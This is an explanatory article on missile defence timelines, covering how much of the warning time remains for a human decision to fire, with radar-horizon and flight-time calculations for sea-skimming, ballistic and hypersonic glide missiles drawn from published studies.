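# How many seconds missile defenders have, and how many are left for a human decision

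## What an engagement timeline is and where a human decides

Missile defence means finding a missile in flight and destroying or diverting it before it hits. Warships, army batteries and national warning networks all do this work. An engagement timeline lists the steps that must happen between the first detection of the missile and its expected impact, and how long each step takes. The whole interval is called the warning time. Machines carry out most of the steps, and people are involved at a few points, mainly to judge whether the object is hostile and to order the shot. The decision budget is the time left for people after subtracting what the machines and the interceptor need. A late order can lose the ship, but a hasty one can kill the wrong people, as happened in 1988 when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that its crew had mistaken for an attacker.

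The length of the warning depends first on the type of missile and its speed. Engineers usually give the speed as a Mach number, the ratio of the missile's speed to the speed of sound in the air around it. Mach 1 is about 340 metres a second at sea level and somewhat less in the colder air above, so the same Mach number is a lower speed there.

A sea-skimming cruise missile flies under power a few metres above the waves, where the Earth's curvature hides it from a ship's radar until it crosses the radar horizon, whose distance depends on the heights of the antenna and the missile. A ballistic missile burns its rocket early and then coasts along a high arc, so it is visible from far away but arrives very fast. Hypersonic missiles fly above Mach 5, the threshold used in *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems. Some are glide vehicles, which a rocket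 releases to glide through the upper atmosphere, and others are cruise missiles with an engine that runs for most of the flight. Many ballistic missiles also exceed Mach 5, but hypersonic missiles are classed separately because they manoeuvre at that speed inside the atmosphere.

### One intercept from detection to result

The US Navy's Ship Self-Defense System connects the sensors and weapons of aircraft carriers and amphibious ships. *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001), written by three of the engineers behind it, explains the system's logic in unusual detail. The hardware has changed since then, but Bode and Watts described much the same sequence for air defence in general twenty years later.

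Detection comes first, and a machine nearly always does it. This step establishes only that something may be there. The first sign may be a radar echo or a radio emission from the attacker. *Detect to Engage Sequence for Fire Control*, a US Navy training text, describes an imaginary attack in which a receiver picks up a signal, matches it almost instantly against a stored library of radars and shows its bearing on a screen. Moments later, the long-range radar finds a faint echo.

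The system uses tracking to determine whether a detection is a real target. Waves, rain and jamming all produce echoes, so software links successive detections into a track and keeps updating its estimate of the chance that the track is false. In the system that Prengaman and colleagues describe, each further detection raises the track's quality score and each miss lowers it. The score a track needs depends on what the ship would do in response. The designers accept a false alert to the crew about once a day, but they want a false automatic missile launch to be a hundred times rarer than a false recommendation to fire. More serious actions therefore require more looks at the target, which take time. A rotating search radar gets a look only every few seconds, so the system hands a doubtful track to a faster fire-control radar. People take part in this process only by choosing beforehand how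 sensitive the system should be.

The next step is identification, or working out whose object it is. The computer compares the object's speed and path with known civilian and military flight routes, and many systems also send a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer. In Bode and Watts's sequence, the human operators then consult their rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may use force, and judge whether the object is a threat. This step is easy to automate badly, and it is where human knowledge can add the most, since a person may know that a flight is running late or that a neighbouring ship has a helicopter up.

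Threat evaluation and weapon assignment follow. The software ranks incoming objects by danger and matches a weapon to each, using parameters that people set earlier. Bode and Watts list no human in the ranking step.

Then a person has to give the order to fire, or a rule has to trigger it. The right to give the order is called engagement authority. On a US warship, the commanding officer holds it. When the commanding officer is absent, it passes to the tactical action officer, who runs the ship's weapons. When people argue about a human decision in missile defence, they mostly mean this order, although the judgment behind it is made in the identification step.

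After the order, the process is automatic again. The launcher readies the interceptor, which then flies to the meeting point. Some interceptors home on the target unaided, while others need the ship's radar to illuminate it. The time from launch to intercept is called the fly-out time, during which a person can do little except, in some systems, abort the intercept.

The last step is to check whether the intercept worked. Radar shows whether the incoming missile's track continues, and if the missile's seeker was transmitting, the loss of that signal may also indicate success (Whitely, 2001, *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development*). Either a person decides from this evidence whether to fire again, or a rule determines it. Waiting for this check before firing a second shot is called shoot-look-shoot, and it takes more time than firing a salvo at the outset.

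### Approving, vetoing and writing the rules

A person can hold one of three roles in this sequence. An approver must say yes to each shot. A supervisor watches a system that fires on its own and can stop it. A rule-setter decides beforehand what the system may fire at and need not act when the missile comes. In practice, the roles differ in what happens if the person does nothing. A supervised system will launch an interceptor even if the supervisor hesitates too long, while a system that needs approval will not launch without it.

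The usual labels are human in, on and out of the loop, but their definitions vary. In US policy, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) summarises it, a human is in the loop if the weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, on the loop if the operator can monitor and halt the engagement, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no further human intervention after someone switches it on. Bode and Watts instead place an operator who approves a target picked by the computer on the loop, along with one who can veto it. An officer who approves the computer's choice may therefore count as in the loop or on it, depending on what "selecting" means. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, people also routinely mix up the official terms. The terms "approver", "supervisor" and "rule-setter" avoid most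 of this confusion.

Bode and Watts base their placement on the argument that time pressure turns approval into a veto with a time limit. In their account, the computer proposes an action, and the operator can refuse it but has no means of examining it. Whether this happens depends on the size of the decision budget, so the question is partly one of arithmetic.

The rule-setter's work is easiest to see in the Ship Self-Defense System's doctrine statements, short forms that officers fill in for a sector of sea around the ship. The sample printed by Prengaman and colleagues lets the system automatically fire two missiles at an air track whose identity is only "unknown" if the track comes from radar, is moving at 500 knots or more, and passes a test concerning friendly identification signals. The same form requires human approval for decoys. Officers can also switch the response from "normal"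 to "sensitive", which makes the system fire earlier but slightly raises the risk of a false shot. In making these choices, officers decide how force will be used and have time to think, but they are deciding about a category of objects rather than the particular object that later appears. Pre-delegation, which grants engagement authority in advance to a lower commander or crew, similarly moves the choice of who decides to an earlier time.

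A single attack can involve all three roles. Whitely retells a fictional engagement from a Navy planning document in which tactical action officers enter their doctrine early in the evening. When an aircraft turns hostile and launches missiles at them, they evaluate the targets, fire in semi-automatic mode, and engage the last missiles in full automatic mode. The story shows how the designers meant people to use the system, but it isn't evidence of how a frightened crew behaves.

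US policy leaves room for all three. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the Congressional Research Service points out that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. The directive also exempts some automatic defences from an extra round of senior review. These are operator-supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases from "time-critical or saturation attacks", which leave the least time for a human decision. The wording may change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.

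### The budget equation

Suppose the defender detects a missile at distance $R$, and the missile flies straight at the defended point at a steady speed $v$. The warning time, from detection to arrival, is then $R/v$.

The defender cannot use all of it. Wreckage and an exploding warhead still do damage at close quarters, so the interceptor has to meet the missile no nearer than some minimum safe distance $d$. The missile would cover that last stretch in $d/v$, which puts the latest acceptable meeting at $R/v - d/v$. An interceptor that starts from the defended point and averages a speed $u$ needs $d/u$ to get there, and has to leave that much sooner. The latest launch time, counted from detection, is therefore

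$$t_{\text{launch}} = \frac{R}{v} - \frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{u}.$$

Detection, tracking, identification, weapon assignment and launch preparation also take time, even if no human pauses over them. Call that machine delay $M$. What remains is the decision budget $B$:

$$B = \frac{R}{v} - \frac{d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - M = \frac{R-d}{v} - \frac{d}{u} - M.$$

The second form shows why speed hurts so much. A faster missile shrinks only the first term, while the fly-out time and the machine delay stay as they were. Doubling the missile's speed thus removes more than half of the budget, and at a speed of

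$$v^{*} = \frac{R-d}{M + d/u}$$

nothing is left. Beyond that speed $B$ is negative. If the missile is only a little faster than $v^{*}$, a launch without any human pause is already too late to keep the safe distance, so handing the decision to the computer does not rescue the shot. Only a smaller $M$, an earlier detection, a faster interceptor or a closer intercept can do that.

The formula assumes that the missile flies in a straight line at constant speed. Real missiles weave, dive and change speed, and a ballistic missile follows a curved path. For these, flight times from a trajectory model replace the quotients, and the subtraction stays the same. An interceptor based away from the defended point also has a different distance to fly. $B$ includes the time taken by everyone involved, so if an operator has to telephone a commander, the call uses up part of it. $B$ ends at the last possible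 launch, so it leaves no time for a second try if the interceptor misses.

One simplification may instead make $B$ somewhat understate the time people have to think. The equation assumes that machine work and human thought happen one after the other, but a good crew starts thinking at the first alert, while the system is still refining the track. The crew has poorer information during that extra time.

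The equation also shows that the usefulness of a veto depends on when the system fires. A system that holds its fire until the latest launch time gives its supervisor the whole of $B$ but gives up the chance of an earlier shot. Firing as soon as the system is ready keeps that chance but leaves the supervisor almost no time before launch. A designer has to choose a point between the two.

### Why published times disagree

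One published time for a missile can be several times as long as another for the same missile, and both can be correct, because the two start or end at different events.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launch | Impact | Total flight time, including any part that nobody saw |
| First detection | Impact | Warning time |
| First detection | Interceptor launch, automatic mode | Machine delay |
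| Alert to the crew | Order to fire | Time that people actually took |

The time between a missile's launch and its impact can overstate how much warning a crew has. When an Iraqi aircraft attacked the American frigate Stark in 1987, the first Exocet missile was launched two minutes before impact, according to the chronology on Station HYPO, a naval-history blog. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact, so the crew did not have two minutes of useful warning.

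Prengaman and colleagues give 20 seconds for a supersonic sea-skimming missile, counted from when it crosses the ship's horizon to impact. Elsewhere in the same article, they show the engagement beginning with a "firm track", which comes later than the horizon crossing. Bode and Watts report "response times" of around six seconds for several short-range systems. These run from detection to engagement in automatic mode and include no human decision, so they are not comparable with the 20 seconds. Military planners sometimes use a broader timeline. The National Academies define a "mission thread" that starts with an opportunity to detect a threat and ends with a commander's assessment, so it can include time before anyone has noticed the threat.

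### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence for the terms of the equation varies widely in quality. Geometry and published speeds give a fairly accurate warning time, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Fly-out times and machine delays come from engineering models, so those estimates are only as good as the models' inputs. Evidence on the human part comes from experiments that time people at simulated consoles and from combat records, which cover real crews under real threat but seldom give times to the second. Official documents show who may give the order, but not how fast they give it.

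Weapon trials may be the best evidence of how the equipment performs, but they are weaker evidence of how quickly a crew decides. Prengaman and colleagues describe live firings as rare in a test programme because missiles and targets are expensive, and much of the data on reaction time came from test sites where nothing was launched. For safety, the Navy used only subsonic targets when it tested the system on a ship with its full crew. It later flew supersonic targets against a remotely controlled test ship with nobody aboard and the system in fully automatic mode. Those firings, the fastest in the programme, therefore did not measure how long a shipboard crew takes to decide.

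Much of the rest is secret. The reaction times of systems in service are largely classified, and so is the base rate of false recommendations to fire that the Ship Self-Defense System's designers tolerate, which they print as "x". Bode and Watts had to build their catalogue from manufacturers' brochures, ministry factsheets and press reports, written by people who often have a reason to flatter the product, and they ask readers to treat the entries as indicative. They add that rules of engagement are mostly opaque and change with the situation, so even a correct figure for what a system can do in automatic mode does not show whether a crew would have it in that mode at a given time. Outsiders know less about the machine delay than about any other term in the budget.

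## Calculating the warning time against sea-skimming missiles

The detection distance $R$ in the budget equation is easiest to estimate for a sea-skimming missile, because simple geometry gives the distance to the radar horizon.

### The radar horizon formula

When the missile comes over the horizon, a straight line from the antenna to the missile just grazes the sea. The grazing point splits this line into two parts, one with its length set by the antenna's height and the other by the missile's height. By Pythagoras's theorem, an observer at height $h$ above a sphere of radius $a$ can see the surface out to a distance of about $\sqrt{2ah}$ if $h$ is tiny compared with $a$. For the Earth, with $h$ in metres and the distance in kilometres, this is $3.57\sqrt{h}$.

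Radar waves reach somewhat farther. Air usually gets thinner and drier with height, and this bends the waves gently downward, so that they partly follow the curve of the sea. Engineers allow for the bending by giving the Earth four-thirds of its true radius, about 8,500 km, and then treating the waves as straight lines. The factor rises from 3.57 to 4.12, and the radar horizon is

$$R_h = 4.12\left(\sqrt{h_a} + \sqrt{h_m}\right),$$

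with $R_h$ in kilometres and the heights of the antenna, $h_a$, and the missile, $h_m$, in metres. The four-thirds rule describes a standard atmosphere and adds about 15 percent to the distance. On a given day, the real bending may be weaker or much stronger.

Published ranges agree with the formula. The think tank CSIS (2021) gives a range of about 25 nautical miles for a sensor at 10 feet and a target at 300 feet, and the formula gives 25.2. For a sensor on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet, both give 144 nautical miles. This longer range explains the interest in airborne radars.

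### A worked example at three speeds

All the inputs in this example are illustrative, and none describes a particular ship or missile. The antenna is 20 m above the water and the missile flies at 5 m. That is the upper end of the 2 to 5 m that the National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001), an expert committee's study for the US Navy, lists for sea-skimmers. The horizon is then

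$$R_h = 4.12\,(4.47 + 2.24) \approx 27.6 \text{ km}.$$

The antenna contributes 18.4 km of this and the missile 9.2 km. Without refraction, the total would be 24 km.

Suppose that the radar detects the missile the instant it crosses the horizon. The interceptor averages 900 m/s, the minimum safe distance is 2 km and the machine delay is 10 s. The missile has to cover 25.6 km before it reaches the safe distance, and the interceptor needs 2.2 s to get there. For a missile at 850 m/s, roughly Mach 2.5, the decision budget is

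$$B = \frac{25{,}600}{850} - \frac{2{,}000}{900} - 10 \approx 30.1 - 2.2 - 10 \approx 18 \text{ s}.$$

The same calculation for a missile just below the speed of sound and for one at Mach 5 gives the other two rows.

| Missile speed (illustrative) | Warning time | Latest launch time | Decision budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s | 92 s | 83 s | 73 s |
| 850 m/s | 32 s | 28 s | 18 s |
| 1,700 m/s | 16 s | 13 s | 3 s |

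The warning time falls from 92 seconds for the slowest missile to 16 seconds for the fastest, a factor of less than six. The decision budget falls by a factor of about 25, because machine delay and fly-out time take a fixed 12 seconds, which is a small part of 92 seconds but most of 16.

With these inputs, the budget reaches zero at about 2,100 m/s, or a little over Mach 6. The National Research Council committee described the same limit in general terms, saying that a ship relying on its own radar may have no shot at a missile that flies low and fast enough, however large the missile's radar echo. The committee judged that most missiles of 2001 were within this limit, but it expected those of 2020 generally to exceed it unless navies used elevated sensors or greatly improved their defences.

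The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change (all values illustrative) | Budget at 300 m/s | Budget at 850 m/s | Budget at 1,700 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73 s | 18 s | 3 s |
| Antenna at 10 m | 55 s | 12 s | 0 s |
| Antenna at 30 m | 87 s | 23 s | 5 s |
| Missile at 2 m | 62 s | 14 s | 1 s |
| Missile at 10 m | 86 s | 22 s | 5 s |
| Machine delay of 5 s | 78 s | 23 s | 8 s |
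| Machine delay of 20 s | 63 s | 8 s | −7 s |

The heights matter more than the machine delay against the slow missile, but less against the fastest one. Against the fastest missile, raising the antenna by half, which is hard to do on a ship, gives the crew about two more seconds, while halving the machine delay gives them five. The time available against very fast sea-skimmers therefore depends most on the machine delay, the term navies keep most secret. An outsider who assumes a 5-second delay will conclude that an officer has time for a quick yes or no, while one who assumes 20 seconds will conclude that the ship cannot fire in time.

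Engineers also fix the total reaction time and calculate how far from the ship the interceptor meets the missile. One textbook exercise detects a missile at 56 km, allows 10 seconds for the reaction and fires an interceptor that flies at Mach 1. If the missile also flies at Mach 1, the two meet about 26 km from the ship. If it flies at Mach 3, they meet at about 11 km. These distances are optimistic for a sea-skimmer, because a radar antenna 20 m above the water can detect a missile at 56 km only if the missile is flying at an altitude of at least about 83 m.

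Applied to the worked example, with 10 seconds of machine delay and no human pause, this method puts the earliest intercepts at 18.5, 9.8 and 3.7 km for the three speeds. Each second that a person then spends on the decision brings the intercept closer to the ship by

$$\frac{uv}{u+v},$$

where $u$ is the interceptor's speed and $v$ the missile's. That is 225 m for the slow missile, 437 m for the middle one and 588 m for the fastest. The budget runs out when the intercept reaches the 2 km limit.

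### Comparing the result with published estimates

A widely repeated estimate is that a warship has 25 to 60 seconds of warning against a sea-skimmer that appears over the horizon 28 to 46 km away. The lower distance closely matches the worked example. Detecting a missile flying at 5 m from 46 km away would require an antenna about 80 m above the water. An antenna 20 m above the water could detect a missile at that distance if the missile were flying at about 45 m, so the upper distance better describes a missile that has not yet descended to its final height.

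The usual estimate of 25 to 60 seconds implies a supersonic missile if the radar detects it at the horizon, 28 km away. Covering that distance in 60 seconds takes a speed of about 470 m/s, and covering it in 25 seconds takes 1,120 m/s. A subsonic missile such as the Exocet would need more than 90 seconds. The estimate fits a subsonic missile only if the radar detects it late, between about 18 and 7.5 km from the ship.

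The shortest official figure comes from the US Navy. In a 2021 Department of Defense call for research proposals, the Navy asked for airborne radars that could warn ships of hypersonic cruise missiles. It wrote that low-flying missiles may be above a ship's radar horizon for "as little as 10 seconds" before impact, and that some supersonic missiles pose similar problems. It did not give the missile speed, missile height or antenna height behind the figure.

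A missile would have to fly at about 2,760 m/s, or Mach 8, to cover the worked example's 27.6 km in 10 seconds. At Mach 5 it covers only 17 km in that time, which is less than the distance from a 20 m antenna to its horizon at the sea surface. With the antenna lowered to 10 m and the missile at 2 m, the horizon is just under 19 km and a Mach 5 missile needs 11 seconds. The Navy's figure is therefore plausible as a worst case, for a very fast missile or a low antenna, and it does not contradict the 16 seconds in the table. With a 10-second machine delay, a 10-second warning would leave no time for the interceptor's flight or a human decision.

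The radar company ARTEMIS used the same number in an abstract for the same Navy topic, where it wrote that a ship's radar "may detect" the missile as little as 10 seconds before impact. The abstract is posted on Inknowvation, a site that lists small-business research awards. The Navy counted from when the missile crosses the horizon, while ARTEMIS counted from detection, which can come later. Because ARTEMIS was responding to the Navy's request, its figure is probably a loose restatement of the Navy's and not independent confirmation.

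Prengaman and colleagues gave 20 seconds for a supersonic sea-skimmer, also counted from the horizon, which falls between the two faster rows of the table. That time fits a missile covering 27.6 km at about 1,400 m/s, or a slower missile and a lower antenna. The published figures mostly agree with the formula once the speeds and heights are stated. However, they all rely on the same geometry, and none of them shows when a real radar detects a real missile.

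### What the geometry leaves out

The horizon formula gives the distance at which the missile comes into the radar's line of sight. Whether the radar can then detect it depends first on the strength of the echo. Engineers express this as the radar cross-section, the area of an ideal reflector that would return the same echo. The National Research Council committee put the head-on cross-section of missiles then in service at 0.001 to 0.1 square metres and expected values ten times smaller by 2020.

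The echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so a radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. A missile with a hundredth of the cross-section is detectable at a little under a third of the distance. A radar that could detect the larger of those missiles at 60 km if no horizon were in the way (again an illustrative figure) would detect the smaller one at only 19 km, well inside the 27.6 km horizon. The budget at 850 m/s then drops from 18 seconds to 8. $R$ should be the shorter of the horizon distance and the radar's range against that target.

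The sea surface complicates this further. Radar waves reach a low missile both directly and by bouncing off the water, and the two sets of waves reinforce each other at some distances and cancel at others. Evaporation also makes the air just above the sea very humid, and the sharp drop in humidity above it creates an evaporation duct, a shallow layer that bends radar waves strongly and can carry them beyond the normal horizon.

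*Radar Detection of Low-Altitude Targets in a Maritime Environment* (Anderson, 1993), a US Navy laboratory report, models a case close to the example above, with a radar at 23.5 m and a small target at 5 m. By the formula, the horizon is 29 km away. In a standard atmosphere, the radar first detected the target at 13.5 km, lost it between 8 and 6.4 km, where the direct and sea-reflected signals cancelled, and then regained it. A missile at 300 m/s would cross that gap in about five seconds. With an evaporation duct 16 m high, the maximum detection range fell to 7.5 km.

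If the other inputs of the worked example stay the same, a subsonic missile detected at 13.5 km leaves people 26 seconds instead of 73, and one detected at 7.5 km leaves them 6. A subsonic missile detected late can therefore leave a crew less time than a supersonic one detected at the horizon.

Anderson's radar was weak, however, and would have had a range of only 7.5 km against this target in empty space. His distances therefore do not apply to a powerful naval radar, which would do better. A duct weakens the signal at some shorter distances but strengthens it beyond the horizon, so it can even help a powerful radar. Anderson cited a worldwide survey in which evaporation ducts were higher than 8 m about 74 percent of the time, and he predicted that his modelled radar would fall well short of its standard range about that often.

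He also tested the model at sea between 1990 and 1991, when his team used a radar on the coast at San Diego to track a boat carrying reflectors 2.6 and 4.9 m above the water. The measurements showed all three predicted effects: stronger signals beyond the horizon, weaker ones at the last peak before it, and a shift in the distance at which the target disappeared. The details for a particular day were harder to predict. On 11 October 1990, one standard model of the air near the surface put the last blind spot at about 9 km, but the radar recorded it at about 7 km. A rival model was more accurate that day but less accurate on another. The trial is good evidence of how radar waves behave over water, but tracking a slow boat with reflectors doesn't test the detection of a fast missile or the performance of a warship's radar.

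Waves also return radar echoes, called sea clutter. Radars filter out much of it by speed, since waves move much more slowly than missiles, but the filtering is imperfect and harder in rough seas. Land causes more trouble, because a headland or island near the coast can hide a missile until it is far inside the calculated horizon, and strong echoes from the ground behind the missile can mask its echo. The National Research Council committee listed flight paths that exploit both effects among the trends that worried it. The horizon formula assumes open water, so it can overestimate the warning time near land.

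Even in open water and calm weather, turning a first echo into a firm track takes time. Suppose, for illustration, that a search radar turns once every four seconds and its software needs three detections to confirm a track. The missile crosses the horizon at a random point in the rotation, so the radar first sweeps past it two seconds later on average, and sweeps past it for the third time eight seconds after the first. If the radar detects the missile on every sweep, a firm track takes 10 seconds on average, which is the entire machine delay allowed in the worked example.

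If the echo is weak and only half the looks succeed, the average rises to 22 seconds. By then, a missile flying at 850 m/s would be about 9 km from the ship. Defenders must launch against it within 28 seconds of its crossing the horizon, which would leave six seconds for identification, weapon assignment, launch preparation and any human decision.

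## Flight-time and detection models for ballistic missiles and hypersonic gliders

Unlike a sea-skimmer, a ballistic missile climbs so high that its flight time limits the warning more than the horizon does. Both limits matter for a hypersonic glider, which flies at an altitude of a few tens of kilometres.

### Flight phases and flight times

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop North Korean missiles, divides an intercontinental flight into three phases. In the boost phase, the rocket burns for three to five minutes and gives off a bright plume. A defender could try to hit the missile then, but only with interceptors based nearby or in orbit. In the midcourse phase, the warhead coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with spent rocket parts and any decoys. The terminal phase begins when the warhead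 re-enters the atmosphere at about 100 km and lasts less than a minute. The full flight from North Korea to Boston, about 11,000 km, takes about 40 minutes.

For a missile that flies a few hundred kilometres, a simple formula gives a good estimate. Ignore the air and the curve of the Earth, and suppose that the missile leaves at 45 degrees, the angle that carries it farthest. With a launch speed $v$, it covers a distance $S = v^2/g$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and it stays up for $\sqrt{2}\,v/g$. Eliminating $v$ gives the flight time

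$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2S}{g}}.$$

For a range of 300 km, the flight time is 247 seconds, or about four minutes. The missile peaks at 75 km, a quarter of its range, and a radar beside the target can detect it almost from launch if no hills are in the way. Better sensors can therefore add very little warning. Kyiv usually gets two to four minutes' warning of a ballistic attack, which is of the same order as this flight time.

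The formula gives 7.5 minutes for 1,000 km and 24 minutes for 10,000 km, but the second figure is too low. Wright and Fetter (2026), in *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, give an intercontinental missile's flight time as 30 to 35 minutes over 9,000 to 10,000 km. On long flights, the ground curves away beneath the missile and gravity weakens with height, so the missile takes longer to come down. Allowing for both effects, the minimum-energy path takes about 8 minutes for 1,000 km and 15 minutes for 3,000 km, counted from the end of the boost phase. Wright and Tracy (2023), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, estimate that the boost phase adds roughly a minute and a half for missiles of this class.

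An attacker can also shorten the flight by choosing a flatter path. Missiles usually fly a minimum-energy trajectory, which needs the least launch speed for a given range and sends an intercontinental warhead more than 1,000 km up. A depressed trajectory is much lower and shorter but needs more speed. For an attack on Washington from the nearest Russian missile field, 7,500 km away, Wright and Fetter give a flight time of about 30 minutes on the minimum-energy trajectory and about 21 minutes on a depressed one that peaks at 300 km. The same missile can carry only 80 percent of its normal payload on the depressed path.

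Their main subject is the fractional orbital bombardment system, which follows a still lower path. It puts a warhead into orbit and brings it down before it has circled the Earth. With an orbit at 120 km, the trip to Washington takes about 18.5 minutes, but the payload drops to 45 percent, which includes the rocket needed to leave orbit.

### Why a surface radar sees a glider late

The radar horizon formula for sea-skimmers also works here, though the antenna's height is now too small to matter. A radar can see a glider at an altitude of 40 km from roughly 820 km away, and an object at 300 km from about 2,250 km away. At 3 km/s, about Mach 10 at the glider's altitude, the glider covers its 820 km in 4.6 minutes. The higher object would take 12.5 minutes to cover its distance at the same speed. The formula slightly overstates both distances, because the air bends radar waves mainly in its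 lowest few kilometres. With no bending, they would be about 710 and 1,900 km.

Wright and Tracy are more cautious, expecting ground radars to detect gliders at 30 to 40 km altitude from a distance of about 400 km or more. The gap may come partly from the lowest angle at which radars can usefully look. A radar whose lowest useful beam points four degrees above the horizontal would first see an object at 40 km altitude from about 420 km away. At 3 km/s, a glider covers 400 km in a little over two minutes.

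How easily radar detects a missile can matter as much as the missile's speed. The National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) examined the claim that a Mach 8 missile would be much harder to shoot down than a Mach 6.5 missile. Using a simple model of the time to detection and interception, it found that a moderate cut in the slower missile's radar cross-section would make up the difference.

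A constant speed of 3 km/s is a simplification, because a glider has no engine and slows down all the way. Wright and Tracy calculate the slowing from the lift-to-drag ratio $L/D$, which measures how much lift the vehicle gets for each unit of air resistance. In level glide, lift must carry the vehicle's weight, less the part that its fast motion around the curved Earth already offsets. Drag is that lift divided by $L/D$. Setting the energy lost to drag equal to the drop in kinetic energy gives the distance a glider covers while slowing from $V_i$ to $V_f$:

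$$S_g = \frac{(L/D)\,V_e^2}{2g}\,\ln\frac{1 - V_f^2/V_e^2}{1 - V_i^2/V_e^2},$$

where $V_e$, about 7.9 km/s, is the speed at which an object would stay in orbit at that height.

Take a glider with $L/D = 2.6$ that flies 3,000 km in total, glides for half of that and has slowed to Mach 5 when it dives. By this equation, it starts gliding at almost Mach 12. It crosses the horizon of a radar at the target when it is nearly 800 km away and still moving at about Mach 9, and it arrives 6.7 minutes later, including about a minute for the dive.

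That is close to a widely quoted estimate by the research organisation RAND, which the American Foreign Policy Council (2019) cites in a primer on hypersonic weapons. RAND estimates that for a 3,000 km flight, a surface radar detects a ballistic warhead about 12 minutes before impact and a glider about 6 minutes before. The horizon formula also gives 12 minutes for a warhead on a minimum-energy trajectory. Both numbers are therefore geometrically correct, but they assume a radar at the target that detects everything above its horizon.

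### Models of long-range gliders

Most public modelling of gliders is based on the Hypersonic Technology Vehicle 2 (HTV-2), a wedge-shaped glider that the United States tested in 2010 and 2011. In *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, Acton (2015) built a simple model of its path, assuming that it settles into its glide after re-entering the atmosphere without bouncing up and down. He fitted the model to Department of Defense data from the tests, estimated a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6, and used the result to calculate the tactical warning time, the warning a country gets once an attack is under way. He estimated that a glider starting at 6.1 km/s can glide for 7,500 km.

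*Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) uses Acton's lift-to-drag ratio and his treatment of re-entry, then computes the glider's speed, direction and height step by step through the rest of the flight. The model gives 7,630 km for the same starting speed. Both models depend on the same test data, so their agreement is more a check on the mathematics than on the weapon's performance.

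They also put the glider and a ballistic warhead, each with a mass of 1,000 kg, on identical rockets. The glider begins its glide ten minutes after launch, 3,100 km from the launch point and at an altitude of 49 km. Air resistance then slows it so much that a glider starting at 6 km/s has lost half its speed after 6,000 km. The ballistic warhead avoids nearly all of this drag. Over intercontinental distances, the glider arrives somewhat sooner than a warhead on a minimum-energy trajectory but later than one on a depressed trajectory, and its delay relative to the depressed trajectory grows with range.

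With their starting values, the glide equation gives about 25 minutes for a 7,500 km flight, between Wright and Fetter's 30 minutes for the minimum-energy trajectory and 21 minutes for the depressed one. The comparison is accurate only to within a minute or two because the rockets differ.

Tracy and Wright next asked whether satellites could still detect the glider after its rocket burned out. Friction with the air heats its skin to well over 1,000 kelvin (above 700°C) for most of the glide, while a ballistic warhead in space usually stays below 300 kelvin. They calculated how much infrared light the hot glider would emit and compared it with the sensitivity of two generations of American warning satellites. The older Defense Support Program satellites could detect a glider that started at 6 km/s for its first 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three quarters of its maximum range.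 The newer Space-Based Infrared System could follow it for almost the whole glide.

Tracy and Wright estimated the thresholds behind these results. They based those for the older satellites on the satellites' routine detection of Iraqi Scud launches in 1991, and those for the newer ones on a 2004 study's description of a hypothetical sensor. They also assumed that the satellite was directly overhead. Their calculated infrared intensities were within about 8 percent of those from an independent, more detailed simulation, but they had no satellite observations of a real glider to test them against.

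The result also applies less well to slower gliders. In the model, the glider becomes too dim for the older satellites to detect below 3.5 km/s, and for the newer type below 1.6 km/s. The glider in the 3,000 km example starts at about 3.5 km/s, so the older satellites would detect its launch and then lose it. The newer ones could keep it in view until nearly the end of its glide, if the assumed sensitivity is right.

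### The speed a glider needs to evade interceptors

Wright and Tracy later studied gliders with ranges of up to about 3,000 km, which armies would use against bases and ships. They compared these gliders with manoeuvring warheads, which a ballistic missile carries through space and which steer only after re-entering the atmosphere. A manoeuvring warhead on a depressed trajectory can also dodge a defence and shift its aim point by hundreds of kilometres.

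To dodge an interceptor inside the atmosphere, a glider has to turn more sharply than the interceptor can follow. The sideways acceleration of either vehicle rises with the square of its speed. A rule of thumb in guidance theory is that the interceptor needs two to three times the target's sideways acceleration to hit it reliably. Wright and Tracy used estimates of mass and lift for an HTV-2-like glider and for the PAC-3 MSE, the most capable interceptor of the American Patriot system, and found that the interceptor has to fly at between 0.8 and 1.2 times the target's speed. They estimate the PAC-3 MSE's speed at Mach 6, so a glider that stays well above Mach 6 during its dive will probably get through.

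Because the glider loses speed in the dive, it has to begin the dive at about Mach 10. To do that after gliding for 1,000 km, it must start its glide at about Mach 13, which requires a heavier rocket. Wright and Tracy's preprint *Hypersonic Weapons-Part 1* (2023) gave the threshold as Mach 9 for a vehicle that loses less speed to drag in the dive. The same calculation gave nearly Mach 12 for a vehicle with more drag. The threshold therefore depends on how much drag slows the vehicle, which outsiders know poorly.

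Patriot can engage a glider that has slowed to Mach 5 before diving. Such a glider also takes 20 percent longer than a manoeuvring warhead on a moderately depressed trajectory to travel 1,000 km, and about 30 percent longer to travel 2,000 to 3,000 km. Gliders that maintain Mach 9 until the dive take less time, but beyond 2,000 km the manoeuvring warhead is still faster.

The next table brings the flight times together. Entries marked "calculated" follow from the formulas and speeds above and are approximate.

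| Threat and range | Total flight time | Time in view of a surface radar |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range ballistic missile, 300 km | 4 min (calculated) | Almost the whole flight |
| Ballistic missile, minimum-energy, 3,000 km | 16 min (calculated) | 12 min (RAND) |
| Manoeuvring warhead, depressed, 3,000 km | 14 min (calculated) | 10 min (calculated) |
| Glider slowing to Mach 5, 3,000 km | 18 min (calculated) | 6 min (RAND) |
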